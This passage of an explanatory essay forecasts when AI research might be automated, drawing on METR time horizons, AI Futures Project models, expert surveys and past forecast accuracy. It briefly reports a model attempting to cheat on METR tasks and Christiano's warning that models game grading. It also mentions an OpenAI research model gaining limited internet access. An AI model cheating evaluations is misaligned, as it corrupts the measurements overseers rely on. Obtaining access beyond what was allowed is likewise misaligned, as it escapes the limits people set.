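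where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If a model's horizon is 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, then b is about 0.83. If the curve held for much longer tasks, the model would complete about one in eight that take a person a month.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with that horizon succeeds at about half of 16-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again therefore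 helps with only some of its failures.

### From 16 hours to a working month

The 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth since 2024 has been faster, at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Companies could raise that share much faster than their total budgets only while it was small.

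Sixteen hours is a convenient starting time horizon for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in the same month, which leaves 5.8 doublings to a working month.

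| Horizon in April 2026 | A working month, if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | About 14 months later, June 2027 | About 24 months later, April 2028 |
| 3 hours at 80% success | About 23 months later, March 2028 | About 41 months later, September 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the result by about as much as assuming the slower trend. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99% success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and the estimate would depend heavily on details of the method.

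### Measurements at the top of the range

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. When a model solves nearly all of them, its time horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the exact curve METR fits. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), written by one of its researchers, reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

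Cheating has caused much more uncertainty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and 71 hours when it excluded them. The difference is 2.7 doublings, which would take 11 to 19 months at the trend's pace. The 95% interval around the 71-hour figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five working years.

### Why a month-long horizon would not date automated research

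METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. It compares the AI with a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when their work was scored by automatic tests.

An agent with a 167-hour horizon could therefore complete about half of month-long projects, if someone had already defined each project and written a test for success. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such test and failed. A longer horizon might come with better research judgment, but METR's tasks don't measure that judgment.

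The horizon is better evidence of how quickly companies can delegate engineering than of how quickly AI research will be automated. The extrapolated dates are a reasonable guide to the automation of research if it needs little judgment beyond what engineering requires. If that judgment is scarce and improves more slowly, the dates are too early, and the trend can't be used to estimate by how much.

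### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to estimate the missing part. Its forecasters include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) orders the milestones as follows.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can do all of an AI company's coding |
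| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research and development, and its research judgment matches the best human's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

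The model has three stages. First, AI takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. Next, AI's research judgment ("research taste") matches that of the best human researcher. In the third stage, once AI research no longer needs people, an intelligence explosion follows if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until more compute arrives. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence arriving a few months after the superhuman AI researcher to an explosion that fizzles out.

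Disagreement about how fast research taste improves has a large effect on the forecast time from automated coder to superintelligence. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland writes that Kokotajlo estimated this rate at 3.0 on the model's scale, while his own estimate was 2.1. Using Lifland's estimate and leaving Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged lengthens Kokotajlo's forecast from 1 year to 1.75 years.

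### How the model gets its dates

The 2025 version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon. It allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecasters had to guess what horizon an automated coder would need. In April 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo reduced his guess for the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

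By August, the AI Futures Project had added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

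The date depends on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. With a starting value of 1.2, the top of the range Kokotajlo takes from METR's later trial of programmers, the same calculation gives 33 months, or May 2029. METR thinks its trial underestimated the benefit. With a starting value of 2 but a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is November 2027.

The evidence for fast growth in uplift comes mainly from surveys where Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one covered a different group. The doubling time may still be roughly right if staff exaggerate by a constant amount, but if they exaggerate more as they come to rely on agents, uplift is growing more slowly than their estimates imply.

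### Revisions and criticisms

The project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, its improved model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, mostly because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, the trend in AI progress had sped up. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

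The 16 August revision moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The forecasters estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75%. Halstead, whose margins are wider than the model's, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes Kokotajlo's August median for the superhuman AI researcher as December 2028. This is consistent with a July 2026 interview in which Kokotajlo expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

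Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw the simple model's results before he set his own uplift values.

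Readers have also objected that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them. If AI makes every programmer 20 times faster but still needs one to plan the work, a company with no programmers produces nothing. The reply on the blog is that AI takes over coding gradually, so the speed-up measures how close AI is to doing all the work. That holds if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones, but planning may be much harder to automate than writing code. Revenue is an even less direct measure, because a company can sell more of the same AI, or lose sales to a competitor while its models improve.

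There is less data on the later milestones than on the first. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers in research taste. The tasks had verifiable answers, unlike the open-ended choices that agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. If the finding holds on harder choices, the middle stage could be short. The August model also takes into account that a company must train a new system before it benefits from better methods, which makes a very fast explosion less likely.

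### Individual forecasts and the reasons for them

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance above 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model first. Like Anthropic, he thinks most progress comes from small engineering steps, so AI could automate the field without many original ideas. OpenAI has a related goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he announced the goal that the company might fail completely, so it isn't a probability forecast.

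Clark's main doubt is whether AI can be creative. When he wrote, a team using a Gemini model had tried about 700 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. That doubt is now much weaker for mathematics, where Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. It remains stronger for AI research, which has no proof checker to confirm that an idea works.

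Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, Digg reported in November 2026. He defines this as AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expected it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. An AI could automate routine research long before it passed that test.

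Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, warned in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that he is worried because training rewards high scores instead of real help, and models are learning to game the grading. His forecast of danger implies that he thinks very capable AI could come within three years, but it doesn't give a median date for automated research.

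Others expect AI to automate research without causing an intelligence explosion. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI, thinks laboratories are automating much of their work, but doubts that greater intelligence alone removes the obstacles to progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because better methods first have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work.

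That argument is weaker for AI companies, which adopt their own tools within weeks and can reorganise around them. It applies more to a technological singularity, which requires rapid change far outside those companies. Kapoor also helped run the shadow evaluations, so his doubts about automated research aren't based only on slow adoption.

### What surveys of researchers found

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally expected agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Interviews with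 25 people can show the range of reasons people give for their views, but the sample is too small to estimate what share of the field holds each view.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both medians assume that this happens this century, and would be later if they included the possibility that it takes longer or never happens.

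METR's earlier *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) tested what people would infer from progress in automating research. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted future acceleration and its social effects under several hypothetical scenarios. The design allows for people who agree on what AI will be able to do but disagree about how much the world would change as a result.

### How much of the disagreement is about the question

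Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from forecasting different events.

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI does all of an AI company's coding | Kokotajlo's April median: mid-2028. Lifland's: mid-2030 |
| AI can build its own successor without people | Clark: over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI does the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Legg: about 65% before 2028 |
| AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis: two to three years from October 2026 |
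| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel: 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap shows how much wording can affect answers. It also suggests that many respondents had no settled view, which is a reason to give little weight to either median.

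Wording doesn't explain all the differences between forecasts, though. The event Hassabis forecasts is about as broad as the panel's, and arguably more demanding because it includes Einstein's kind of originality, yet his date is around twenty years earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and definition of an automated coder, but they chose different inputs, and their April medians were two years apart. Lifland guesses that, apart from the inputs, they differ most in their intuitions about how soon progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder.

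There is also wide uncertainty around the panel's medians. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. An expert with a median of 2050 can still give 2030 a real chance, and so differ from someone who puts 60% on 2028 only in how likely they think an early date is.

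### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

He too underestimated the pace of progress, although he was more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

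Forecasts about original mathematics did worst. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd dates the first solution to September 2026. A solution that early doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but most of these experts clearly expected a longer wait.

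Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median was also close on several other benchmarks, although it was 20 points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. The annual *State of AI Report* has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

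Todd's results are a good reason to discount the panel's late dates somewhat, since superforecasters and experts have both underestimated progress on questions that could be checked within two years. But those questions were mostly about benchmark scores and revenues, and underestimating benchmark scores doesn't show how long it will take to automate work that no benchmark measures. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right.

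Among older forecasts, Good's twentieth-century date for an ultraintelligent machine has passed. The thirty years that Vinge allowed in 1993 have also passed, though his outer limit was 2030. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for the singularity are still possible, and 2029 no longer looks eccentric beside the forecasts of Legg and Hassabis.

About 25 years ago, Kurzweil and Legg predicted dates in the late 2020s by comparing the growth of computing with the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed his forecast to 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what others expected at the time. But the method gave Moravec two dates thirty years apart, and people remember the predictions that now look close.

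### Deliberate delay

The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, but in 2026 some of them didn't. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for about eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). If the time horizon doubles every four months, an eleven-day delay makes it about 6% shorter than it would otherwise be, a difference far smaller than the measurement error.

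Longer waits between model generations would matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The wait would delay the use of an improved model in further research, so it could slow the feedback without stopping other work.

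In a rough estimate from Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5, lengthening every development cycle from six months to eight or nine would increase the time a small improvement takes to double in effect from about ten months to 14 or 15. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait and the rule would apply only to large jumps in ability. A company could also plan for the wait by overlapping it with the next model's training.

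A much longer delay would need an agreement between governments. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would verify each other's compliance, and AI development would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. The project puts the chance of this or something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

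Such a pause could also make a later acceleration faster. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the agreement broke down, companies would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. The plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built after the agreement if the agreement collapses.
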